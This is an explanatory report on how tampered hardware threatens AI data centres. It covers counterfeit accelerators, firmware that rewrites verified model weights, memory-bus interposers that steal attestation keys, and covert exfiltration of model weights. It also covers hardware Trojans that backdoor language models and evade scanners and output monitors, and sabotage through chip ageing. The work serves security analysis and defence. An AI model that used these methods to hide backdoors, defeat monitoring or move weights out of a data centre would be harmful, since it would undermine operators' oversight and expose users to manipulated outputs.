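An attacker has time to tamper with a server that sits in a warehouse for weeks, but not with one on the production line. Staff with a key and a reason to be there can open a box, rewrite firmware or swap an accelerator, then reseal the box. Tamper-evident packaging makes this harder to conceal.

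Brokers buy surplus or used stock and resell it. A part may pass through several brokers, and each new set of documents can make its origin harder to trace. Buyers often go to brokers for parts that the manufacturer no longer makes, or for accelerators they cannot get from an authorised dealer.

Export controls have added another reason to falsify documents. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the chief executive of a California technology company over $300 million of NVIDIA AI servers. Prosecutors say the servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes relabelled goods, companies that appeared legitimate and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Although none of this amounts to tampering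 with the machines, it suggests that people can move large quantities of AI hardware under a false description, and that a buyer at the end of such a route has little idea who has opened the boxes.

Shipping is the last stage, and the best one for an attacker who wants to reach a particular customer, because each package is labelled with its destination. *Interdiction* means intercepting goods in transit to alter or replace them. The attacker has to finish before anyone notices the delay, which favours methods prepared in advance, such as loading a ready-made firmware image. Intelligence and customs agencies have an advantage because they can hold up a parcel without explaining why.

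### Counterfeit chips

Most counterfeit parts in the supply chain come from people seeking profit. US defence purchasing rules, as summarised by I-Connect007, define counterfeits broadly to include used parts presented as new and parts with a false grade, serial number, date code or performance rating. Engineers commonly distinguish four types of counterfeit.

| Type | What the buyer receives | What may give it away |
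|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip, often from a scrapped board, sold as new | Signs of wear, traces of old solder |
| Remarked | A genuine chip with markings for a better or different one | Sanding marks, or failure at the claimed speed or temperature |
| Overproduced | A chip that a contractor made beyond the designer's order | A serial number missing from the designer's records |
| Cloned | A copy made without the designer's permission | Differences in the silicon or in its behaviour |

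Clones are the easiest counterfeits to sabotage, because whoever makes the copy controls all of its circuitry. They are also the least practical type for AI accelerators, because a cloner would need the complete design and a foundry able to manufacture it. An overproduced chip may be identical to a legitimate one, but it may not have passed the designer's tests. Recycled and remarked chips have unaltered circuitry and are mainly a reliability risk.

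The American company ERAI collects reports of suspect parts from across the electronics industry. It received 1,055 in 2024, the highest total since 2015 (Akhoundov, *2024 Annual Report*), and 748 in 2025, a fall of 29.1% (Akhoundov, *2025 Annual Report*). The 2024 total included a single batch of 248 parts from the US government, without which the fall would have been only 7.4%. About 69% of the parts reported in 2025 were suspected counterfeits, and the rest had other defects. These figures include only parts that somebody noticed and chose to report, so they don't measure how many counterfeits are in use.

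Counterfeits include parts still in production, which made up 36% of the parts reported in 2025. Obsolete parts made up 60%. Programmable logic chips, whose circuits the customer configures after purchase, were the most frequently reported type. The server maker Supermicro appeared for the first time in ERAI's list of affected brands. That could reflect a single report, and it doesn't mean that the company's own deliveries contained counterfeits.

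Electrical tests miss many of these parts. Akhoundov found that 24% of the suspected counterfeits in 2025 had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one. He concludes that almost a quarter would escape a buyer who relied on electrical tests alone. The true share may be much higher, because the remaining 64% apparently had no electrical result on file, and two in three of the parts with a result had passed. Akhoundov also suspects that companies often don't report tests that a part passed. A counterfeit that passes an electrical test typically contains a genuine chip with a false history, so these figures don't directly measure how well the tests would find a Trojan.

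Worldwide chip sales grew by about 26% in 2025, while reports of suspect parts fell. Akhoundov suggests this is partly because AI chips accounted for about 35% of the growth and are harder to counterfeit, given their complexity and the legal controls on them.

Counterfeiters have had more success with gaming cards. In June 2025 a technician examined four cards sold as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and found chips from the older RTX 3000 series in three of them, according to TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes*. Someone had erased the original markings and laser-engraved "AD102", the name of the RTX 4090's processor. heise online's *Counterfeit GeForce graphics cards* describes similar cards with sanded and re-engraved processors, probably from the RTX 3090 or a close relative.

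Forgeries have since become more convincing. In a case that circulated in April 2026, the repair shop Northwest Repair received a dead RTX 4090 that a customer had bought used on eBay. Both the processor and the memory chips had false engravings. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* reports that the markings looked right, and that the technician became suspicious only after seeing a disturbed solder pad and faint streaks under a microscope. Small components around the processor were also in slightly different places from those on a real card. The technician thought only a factory could have done such work, but it may have taken less skill than that, since the card never worked and the forgers didn't need to get the connections right.

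These cards were consumer products, and most were useless. They are good evidence that somebody can disguise one NVIDIA chip as another well enough to fool a careful buyer who looks only at the outside, but they give little reason to think a fake accelerator could enter a data centre unnoticed, because the operator would switch it on and could then discover the fake.

Modified cards that work are more relevant. heise online notes that Chinese workshops sell RTX 4090s with twice the original memory and seem to have little trouble altering the cards' start-up firmware. In September 2026, *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) described how to unlock the CMP 170HX, which NVIDIA sold with much of its performance disabled. Unlocked, the card delivers 200 trillion operations per second and has 64 gigabytes of usable memory, which brings it close to NVIDIA's A100 data-centre accelerator. The owners of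 these cards wanted the changes, but someone who can make a card perform like a more expensive model could also sell it as that model, and a check that measured only its speed might not expose the fraud.

### Changing a model from the machine that runs it

In October 2026 Eclypsium published a report on how an attacker could change an AI model's answers by tampering with the computer it runs on. Garland (2026) announced on Eclypsium's website, in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, that NVIDIA took part in the work.

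The attack changes a model after its operator has checked it. A model consists mainly of *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. An operator can verify the file of weights before loading it, but once the weights are in the memory of the host computer and the GPU, any component with enough privileges can overwrite them. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) reports that Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the state that produces the answers. The same gap exposes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. In one example, the researchers altered the weights, which affected the information the model gave.

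*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input and output devices among the many components with that kind of access. The host machine is the easiest target, because it runs an operating system and graphics drivers that an attacker can compromise by familiar means. Eclypsium's examples include biasing a code-writing model to choose an unsafe software library or weaken the check that a program is connected to the right server. Such a change could spread into other companies' products while the model still seemed to work normally.

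The attacks that Eclypsium describes work through firmware and privileged software and leave NVIDIA's circuits unchanged, though news coverage, such as *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), described them as hacking hardware. They matter for the supply chain because someone who loads firmware at the factory, or rewrites it in a warehouse, can obtain the necessary privileges before the owner installs any defences. The demonstration starts with an attacker who already has those privileges, so it does not show how easily someone could get them by tampering with a delivery.

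Eclypsium, which sells tools that monitor firmware and AI infrastructure, has a commercial interest in these findings. Eclypsium (2025) announced in December that it had joined Inception, NVIDIA's programme for startups. Readers don't have to rely on the company for the basic mechanism, since software that can write to memory can change the numbers stored there. Garland's claim that such an attack could remain invisible to traditional security controls calls for more caution, because Eclypsium's products are meant to fill that gap.

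### Devices between processor and memory

*Confidential computing* is meant to protect data even from the person who runs the machine. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts whatever it sends from there to memory. It also signs an attestation statement so a remote customer can check that the protection is on. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all sell versions of this. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* summarises the promise as privacy and integrity for the user's data and correct computation on servers the user does not control.

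An attacker with physical access can put a small board, called an *interposer*, between a memory module and its socket and record the signals passing through it. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used such a board against Intel's SGX, an earlier form of the protection. SGX encrypted the contents of memory but not the addresses, so the attacker could see which locations a program used and in what order. For some programs, this is enough to reveal secret data.

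The equipment used to cost around $170,000, by earlier estimates. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech presented TEE.fail, which works on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. Their device uses ordinary electronic equipment and costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

TEE.fail relies on a weakness in the encryption. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, so an observer who cannot read the values can still see when one repeats. The researchers could work out a secret key by watching for these repetitions while the processor handled it. AMD had added a feature that stops other software on the machine from reading the encrypted data, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the signals on the wires.

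The keys they recovered included those that machines use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid statement that an unprotected machine is protected. As SecurityWeek explains, the researchers could also use the stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without any protection. A customer could therefore receive a valid attestation and send confidential data to a machine whose operator can read everything.

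AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack works. AMD plans no countermeasure, because it never designed the protection to withstand physical attacks. This is consistent with its published specification, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use attestation to check hardware that strangers have handled.

A TEE.fail interposer would be impractical to leave in a server for delivery, because it occupies a memory socket, needs recording equipment and would be obvious to anyone who opened the case. An attacker who holds the server for a few days might do better to extract its attestation key, remove the interposer and send the server on, leaving nothing for the buyer to find. The stolen key should stay useful until an update or a reset replaces it.

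Another interposer could stay in place. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an earlier low-cost device for DDR4, the previous generation of memory, that defeated the processor's start-up check. The processor looks for two addresses that lead to the same memory cell, because an attacker could use one to reach data protected under the other. The device behaved normally during this check and redirected addresses only afterwards. A server containing one could pass an inspection based on its own start-up tests.

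An attacker may not need to open the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack takes control of the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw in how firmware is decrypted, then reads out the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Because this secret is fixed in the chip, replacing the derived keys would not make the chip trustworthy again. Someone who had the processor before delivery could have copied the secret without leaving a mark.

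### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest proof that a state can tamper with a supply chain comes from Lebanon. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed at least 37 people and injured about 3,000, according to the Lebanese authorities. In November 2024 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

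The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo, which said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. A Reuters investigation in October 2024 found that the explosive was a thin sheet hidden between the two cells of the battery, with a detonator that contained no metal. Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing. Some users noticed that the batteries drained quickly, but Hezbollah was not suspicious enough to stop handing out the pagers.

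The pager operation worked because its planners controlled the supplier and could build the device they wanted from the start, without needing to alter a chip. Hezbollah also had no trustworthy pager of the same model for comparison. But unlike a hidden explosive, which has to work only once, a hidden circuit in a data centre has to remain useful for months while engineers try to explain every fault.

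The US Senate's findings on counterfeit military parts are also well established, although they concern fraud. In May 2012 the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had access to company records and sworn testimony, reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. It traced over 100 of these cases back through the supply chain, and more than 70% led to China. Suspect parts had reached transport aircraft, a Navy helicopter and a maritime patrol plane. In the C-130J transport, suspect memory chips went into the display that shows pilots the state of the engines. The committee was mainly concerned that old or substandard parts would fail. The cases it described did not involve spying circuits, but they show that counterfeit chips could pass through several suppliers and a major defence contractor into a finished aircraft.

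The best evidence of computer equipment being intercepted is an internal document of the US National Security Agency (NSA) from June 2010, which Glenn Greenwald published in his book *No Place to Hide* in May 2014. According to the document, NSA staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets abroad, took them to a secret location, installed implants and sent them on. Photographs showed staff opening a Cisco box. The document also described an implant that contacted the agency's servers months after delivery.

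A catalogue of NSA tools that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 listed firmware implants for Dell and HP servers, and a device that attached to the debugging connector on a server's main board. The agency seems not to have needed to alter silicon for these purposes. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, protested to President Obama, and the company later offered to ship its most sensitive customers' equipment to addresses unconnected with them. The evidence for the practice is strong because it comes from the organisation that carried it out, but it gives little indication of how many machines the NSA altered or whether the practice continues.

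Evidence from AI shipments is more limited. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some deliveries of advanced chips, to find out whether anyone diverted them to China. Its unnamed sources said the trackers had gone into shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers containing NVIDIA and AMD chips. Most were in the packaging, but some were inside the servers. In a US court case that month, prosecutors quoted a message in which one alleged smuggler warned another to look for trackers. Dell said it knew of no such government programme.

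A tracker is separate from the server's circuits and does not affect how they work. But someone who can open an AI server in transit to hide a tracker could also reach its firmware and memory sockets. Some resellers reportedly found and removed trackers, which illustrates that a determined search can find an added object.

The most famous and most disputed allegation of a chip implant appeared in October 2018 in "The Big Hack", a *Bloomberg Businessweek* article by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. Citing 17 sources, most of them anonymous, the article alleged that Chinese military agents had made subcontractors add tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. If the account is right, the tampering took place during board assembly and did not involve a foundry.

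Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt those denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its boards, including samples of those sold to Apple and Amazon, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware expert named in the article, said afterwards that the reporters' account closely resembled hypothetical examples he had given them, and that the resemblance had made him uneasy.

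Bloomberg stood by its story and published a second one, "The Long Hack", in February 2021. The second story named several former officials and added allegations that attackers had altered the start-up firmware of Supermicro machines. Supermicro called it a mix of inaccurate allegations. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board since. This counts heavily against the original account, because thousands of such servers were in use and many engineers had a strong incentive to find an implant. Elkins's cheap experiment indicates that the technique is feasible, but it is not evidence that anyone used it on these servers.

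### Has anyone confirmed a Trojan from a foundry?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a foundry inserting a Trojan into a product that reached customers. The incidents above involve whole devices, packages, boards, firmware or the sale of counterfeit parts. Other cases that people sometimes cite concern the chip's designer rather than the foundry, or rest on rumour.

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way to access the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with military uses. They attributed the feature to the company that had designed the chip, although journalists blamed China in early headlines. Microsemi, which owned the company, denied that the feature was a deliberate backdoor. China's 2025 allegations about NVIDIA's H20, which NVIDIA rejected, also concern a designer's own product.

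In 2007, Syrian air defences failed to stop an Israeli air strike. Observers speculated that a hidden switch in a commercial processor had disabled the radar, as Sally Adee reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. No one has published evidence for this.

A leaked NSA budget document comes somewhat closer. *The New York Times* reported in September 2013 that the agency had sought access to certain encryption chips, either by working with their makers to insert backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. The report did not establish which method the agency had used, and working with a chip's maker is different from a foundry sabotaging a chip without its designer's knowledge.

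Some chips may contain Trojans even though no case has been confirmed, because buyers rarely take chips apart to check every layer, and a government that discovered a Trojan might keep quiet and watch who used it. However, leaks have exposed several secret operations against computer equipment, and those operations used easier methods. An agency that can rewrite a server's firmware in a warehouse has little reason to recruit someone at a foundry, unless the target inspects its deliveries thoroughly or replaces all the firmware on arrival. The operators of the most sensitive AI data centres may come to do both, which would make altered chips more attractive to attackers.

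## What compromised hardware could do to AI systems

An attacker who has altered the hardware in an AI data centre could steal models, change what the models learn or answer, or stop the machines from working. Theft is the hardest of these, because the altered component has to read a model's weights and then get them out of the data centre. Sabotage can be as simple as corrupting some calculations, and may need no contact with the outside.

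### Stealing model weights

The weights are exposed in several places. According to *CloakLM* (2026), servers copy them from the host computer to the GPU over an unencrypted link, then keep them in large continuous blocks of the GPU's memory. A device inserted into that link could record them. Confidential computing can encrypt the link, but the GPU has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so a Trojan inside the GPU could still read them.

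Getting a model's weights out of a device is harder. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Trojan for small devices that combine an AI accelerator with a Wi-Fi transmitter. Every Wi-Fi frame starts with a fixed pattern of 12 tones, which the receiver uses to synchronise and then discards. In each frame, the Trojan hides one byte of the weights in eight of these tones, weakening a tone by 15% for a 1 and leaving it unchanged for a 0. The normal connection works as well as before. An attacker with a modified receiver, perhaps 30 to 50 metres away indoors, can measure the tones and rebuild the model.

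On a busy connection, this channel carries about 3,105 bytes a second. The largest model Barbaza and colleagues tested, a 22-megabyte image classifier, took just under two hours to transmit. With a weak signal, the attacker would have to record the weights nine times and take a majority vote on each bit. The researchers ran the radio link on real circuit boards, but left out the accelerator and supplied the weights from outside.

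At that speed, sending a terabyte of weights (a trillion parameters at one byte each) would take about ten years. A data-centre GPU also has no Wi-Fi transmitter, and usually holds only part of a large model. A thief would do better to use the data centre's network connection and hide the weights in replies to users.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how many days this would take:

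*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*).

*M* is the size of the model and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the amount of data each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the defender has probability *p* of noticing each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

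Suppose the attacker's accounts together receive 100 gigabytes a day, and 1% of that can carry hidden data. Stealing a terabyte of model weights then takes 1,000 days, and with a 1% daily risk of detection the attacker has about 1 chance in 23,000 of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size cuts the theft to about 63 days and raises the chance of success to 53%. Brown and colleagues achieved that compression on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After some retraining, the restored copy lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Their measurements suggest that larger models may compress further.

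This compression takes software and plenty of memory, so a few hidden gates could not carry it out. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the server. In such a theft, an altered chip would be most useful for giving the attacker access, for example by switching off the isolation that stops one program from reading another's memory. An attacker who already has the encrypted weights file needs only the key. A 32-byte key would take about a hundredth of a second to send, even over the Wi-Fi channel.

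Model weights are much larger than the text that users receive, so a data centre can limit how much data leaves it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes can leave, an attacker cannot steal more than that by any method. Anthropic uses such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for hardware to enforce them. However, a limit does little to protect something as small as a 32-byte key, and it covers only the channels that it measures. An attacker could also tamper with the device that enforces the limit, since that device has its own supply chain.

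### Changing a model's answers

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a coloured sticker on a road sign or an odd word in a question. Attackers usually put the backdoor into the weights, where a defender can look for it. Compromised firmware can change the weights after the defender has checked them, and a Trojan in the accelerator can make the change where no software can inspect it.

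*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which describes itself as the first work on the subject, proposed altering the circuits that process a network's intermediate results while leaving the weights alone. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues made a programmable Trojan, because the designer of an accelerator rarely knows which model it will run, and the model may not exist yet. The Trojan does nothing until someone loads it with a short list of replacement weights, and then swaps them in as the original ones enter the chip.

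Researchers added a hardware Trojan that replaces model weights to a commercial accelerator design running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. Replacing 30 weights (0.069% of the total) was enough to make a traffic-sign system read a stop sign as "right of way" when a sticker covered about 6% of the image. The model file stayed unchanged, so it would pass a cryptographic check. But the attacker has to obtain the deployed model, work out which weights to replace and get the list into the chip. A dishonest workshop could do this to a car, while in a guarded data centre the attacker would probably need a second accomplice or a software break-in.

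In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between the model and the chip. They edited an image classifier so that the trigger made up to three of its neurons unusually active, which has no effect on the answer on an ordinary chip. The altered chip monitors a few bits of those neurons' values and, when the values are high enough, raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

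*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* extends this to language models, which produce whole replies instead of picking a label. The hidden circuit compares up to eight pairs of values inside the model. If the larger value in every pair is the one the attacker expects, the circuit writes a few unusual numbers into a later step of the calculation. The edited weights respond to those numbers by steering the reply. The trigger can be a word the model itself writes, so a filter on users' questions would not catch it.

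| Work | Other access the attacker needs | Attack success | Added circuitry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | The deployed model, and a way to program the Trojan | 78% | 0.24% |
| Amgain and colleagues | Permission or opportunity to edit the model | Close to 100% | As low as 0.01% |
| *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* | Permission or opportunity to edit the model | Up to 99.9% for refusals, about 82% for harmful requests | 4 lookup tables and 6 flip-flops |

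When the backdoor trigger was present, one of the edited language models refused about 3% of harmless requests on trusted hardware, much like the original model, and 99.9% on the altered hardware. A backdoor scanner failed to find the trigger. A test that examines a model's replies caught more than 90% of the harmful responses when the harmful text began at the first word, but 12% or fewer when the attacker delayed it until after 32 ordinary tokens (word fragments).

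All of these attacks target FPGAs or custom chips for small devices, and Amgain and colleagues explicitly exclude commercial GPUs. On a data-centre GPU, the hidden circuit would also have to find the right values in a model that software has divided among many chips and may divide differently after the next update. A programmable Trojan could handle this better than a fixed one, but somebody would still have to keep its instructions up to date.

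### Corrupting training

A Trojan that changes a model's answers stops working when the owner moves the model to clean hardware, but damage done during training stays in the weights. This makes training an attractive target, although the evidence that anyone could plant a chosen behaviour this way is much weaker. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists model corruption and backdoors among the possible effects of a Trojan in a GPU, but doesn't demonstrate an attack.

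During training, each group of chips calculates how the weights should change to reduce the model's errors on that group's share of the data. The system averages these changes and applies the result. If one of 1,000 groups contains an altered chip, that group normally contributes only one-thousandth of the average. An enormous false value could still ruin the average, but engineers would probably notice the sudden drop in the model's performance and go back to an earlier saved copy. If every chip contains the same Trojan, averaging does not provide this protection.

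Making a model slightly worse would be easier than giving it a particular backdoor, because the attacker could introduce errors too small to stand out without understanding the model. Even chips that nobody has tampered with sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. An engineer who found a few more such errors would naturally suspect a faulty part rather than sabotage.

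### Disabling a cluster

A Trojan can disable a chip by controlling just one essential signal, such as the clock. Controlling when the chip fails is harder. The attacker could send a trigger over the network, or as text in a question to a public chatbot, since the accelerator has to process whatever users type. Neither method works on an isolated cluster. A timer would work there, but the machines would be unlikely to fail together, because chips start up at different times and a simple counter resets when the power goes off.

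A saboteur may not have to shut down a computing cluster to disrupt AI training. In a large training run, the chips wait for one another, so a single failure can stop the whole job. One of Meta's runs stopped about once every three hours on average, and the company's engineers kept it going by replacing faulty parts and restarting from saved copies. A saboteur who made failures several times more frequent could waste a great deal of expensive computing time.

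An attacker can make chips wear out early without building in a trigger or a timer. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, show how an attacker might do this by altering the multiply-accumulate unit, the circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. An accelerator contains thousands of these units, and AI models depend on them for almost all their computation. In the paper's scenario, a foundry or a supplier of design blocks alters the circuit before manufacture, while the chip's designer is honest and tests the finished product.

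The multiplier consists largely of full adders, each of which adds three bits. The attacker can swap an adder's three input wires without changing the sum, but the swap affects how the adder wears, because some of its transistors age while their input is 0. If one wire carries a 0 more often than the others, the attacker can connect it to the transistors whose ageing will delay the result most.

Heidary and Joardar's software finds the slowest paths through the multiplier and simulates all six possible orders of the three input wires at each adder. It keeps the most harmful change and repeats the search. Reordering the wires adds nothing to the chip, so the multiplier stays the same size and passes a test of its arithmetic when new.

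In Heidary and Joardar's simulations, rewiring every adder on the slowest path of an 8-bit multiplier added 29% to its delay after four years, on top of normal ageing, and 48% in another common multiplier design. They assumed that the manufacturer had left a margin for four years of normal ageing. When every adder in the first multiplier was rewired, 16% of all possible pairs of inputs took too long after four years, compared with 3% when only the slowest path was rewired. Of two older proposals, one reached 2% by changing the transistors' properties and the other reached 7% by adding circuits that alter the timing.

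The effect on AI models varied widely. With only the slowest path rewired, an image classifier called VGG11 fell from 82% accuracy to 22% on 6-bit multipliers, and from 86% to 56% on 16-bit ones. BERT, a small language model, lost about 15% on a simple test that involves labeling sentences as positive or negative. The largest loss in any experiment was 64%, and the average loss with every adder rewired was 38%.

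Heidary and Joardar tested small models in simulation rather than building a chip, and the 22 nm process they simulated is several generations behind the ones used for today's leading accelerators. Accuracy held steady for the first years, until the delay had used up the timing margin, and by then an operator might have moved its most important work to newer machines. An operator who diagnosed the problem could get correct answers again by running the chips more slowly, but would still lose computing power, which may be all the saboteur wanted.

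### A few factories for most of the world's AI chips

Most companies that design leading AI accelerators, including NVIDIA, AMD and Google, use TSMC to manufacture their chips. The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC took 71% of the revenue of the world's largest foundries in the third quarter of 2025, followed by Samsung with about 7%. These figures include older types of chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is higher.

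Packaging is similarly concentrated. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that NVIDIA would need about 595,000 wafers' worth of CoWoS packaging in 2026, around 60% of world demand, and that TSMC would supply about 510,000 of them. New factories outside Taiwan have not yet ended this dependence. In October 2025 NVIDIA and TSMC presented the first wafer of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips made in Arizona, but the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The packaging company Amkor planned to start production at its own Arizona plant in early 2028.

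If someone successfully tampered with chips at a major foundry, the altered chips could reach several AI developers and governments at once. Victims who discovered the tampering would have few other foundries to turn to, and moving a design to another foundry takes years.

Few plants make AI chips, but an attacker still could not compromise every chip with a single edit. NVIDIA's and Google's accelerators have different layouts, so a Trojan that targets a specific circuit needs a separate version for each. A corrupted standard-cell library or tampered design tool could affect several products, but the attacker would have less control over the effect on each. The small number of plants also helps defenders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the chip supply chain as narrow enough to monitor, and monitoring would be much harder if hundreds of factories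 could make these chips.

### Distrust between the United States and China

American concern about tampering tends to focus on foreign factories and suppliers. China worries about American tampering, because many of its AI companies want accelerators that an American company designs.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful accelerator that NVIDIA had designed for China to comply with US export controls. The agency referred to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

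NVIDIA denied that its chips have any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be dangerous whoever held it, because hackers could find and use it. Outsiders cannot easily check such a denial. But an accusation without evidence gives little reason to believe that the backdoor exists, and China also had a commercial motive for making one, since it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips.

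The allegation had consequences anyway. In August 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and NVIDIA told some suppliers to stop work on it, according to news reports. In November Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips. The US government has since allowed sales of the more powerful H200 and still permits them case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

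US lawmakers have moved closer to requiring what China says it fears. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use a mechanism that checks whether the chips have been diverted to a forbidden destination. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. These include periodic inspections, so the bill would not necessarily put a tracker in every chip. The requirement would take effect within a year of the bill becoming law. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when an inspection is due could move smuggled chips beforehand.

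Negotiators included the act in the annual defence bill, whose text they released on 8 December 2026. On 9 December, the bill still needed final votes in both chambers of Congress, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

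The strictest option is a chip that answers a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal must come from within about 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply proves little, because the connection may have been slow. Several servers in different countries can narrow down the chip's location.

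In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

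A location check is much more limited than a remote kill switch, and a manufacturer can document it openly. A Chinese buyer would still have to trust that the chip reports only what the manufacturer says it reports. The more firmly the United States builds such a feature into the chip, the harder it is for that buyer to remove or examine it.

### Chips that report on their own use

The same difficulty affects proposals for international agreements on AI. Two rival states might agree to limit the computing power they use to train a model, or to test a model before releasing it. Each would want proof that the other was complying. AI chips could provide that proof by keeping a log of their work and signing it with a secret key.

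The inspecting state has to worry that the log is false. The host state controls the building and could extract the signing key, as researchers did with memory interposers, and use it to sign false logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their location. The host state also has to worry that the chip, which may come from the rival's company, could leak the models it is supposed to monitor. A Trojan could serve either side, depending on who had access to the supply chain.

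Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that features inside the chip would give the clearest view of how people use it, but list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with this approach. They propose adding separate devices that both states have examined. A *network tap* would copy the data passing between accelerators, so that inspectors could compare it with the work the data centre had declared. Other sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use, from which inspectors could estimate how much computing was done. A small, jointly guarded cluster could then rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results matched.

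These taps and sensors could be much simpler than a GPU, which would make them easier to inspect, and operators could attach some versions to accelerators they already own. If a compromised accelerator signed a false statement, its traffic and power use would also have to be consistent with that statement. The taps and sensors could also contain Trojans, so both states would have to oversee their design, manufacture and installation, and protect them with enclosures that reveal tampering.

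Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check compliance: the chip's own features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The last three depend on people and could start fairly soon. Much of the technology for the first three does not exist yet or lacks serious testing, and Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around it until the problems they list are solved.

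## Testing finished chips for hidden changes

A state or company that distrusts its supplier can begin by running tests on the finished chips. It can check whether a chip's outputs are correct, or measure *side channels*, which are physical traces of the chip's operation such as power use, timing and radio emission. Most of these tests leave the chip usable, so a buyer could in principle test every chip delivered.

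### Why factory tests miss a dormant Trojan

Factory tests look for manufacturing defects. Software reads the netlist and lists the ways each part of the circuit could fail, such as a wire stuck at 0 or a signal that arrives late. It then generates input patterns that would expose those failures. Because the software works from the original design, it produces no patterns for gates that somebody added later.

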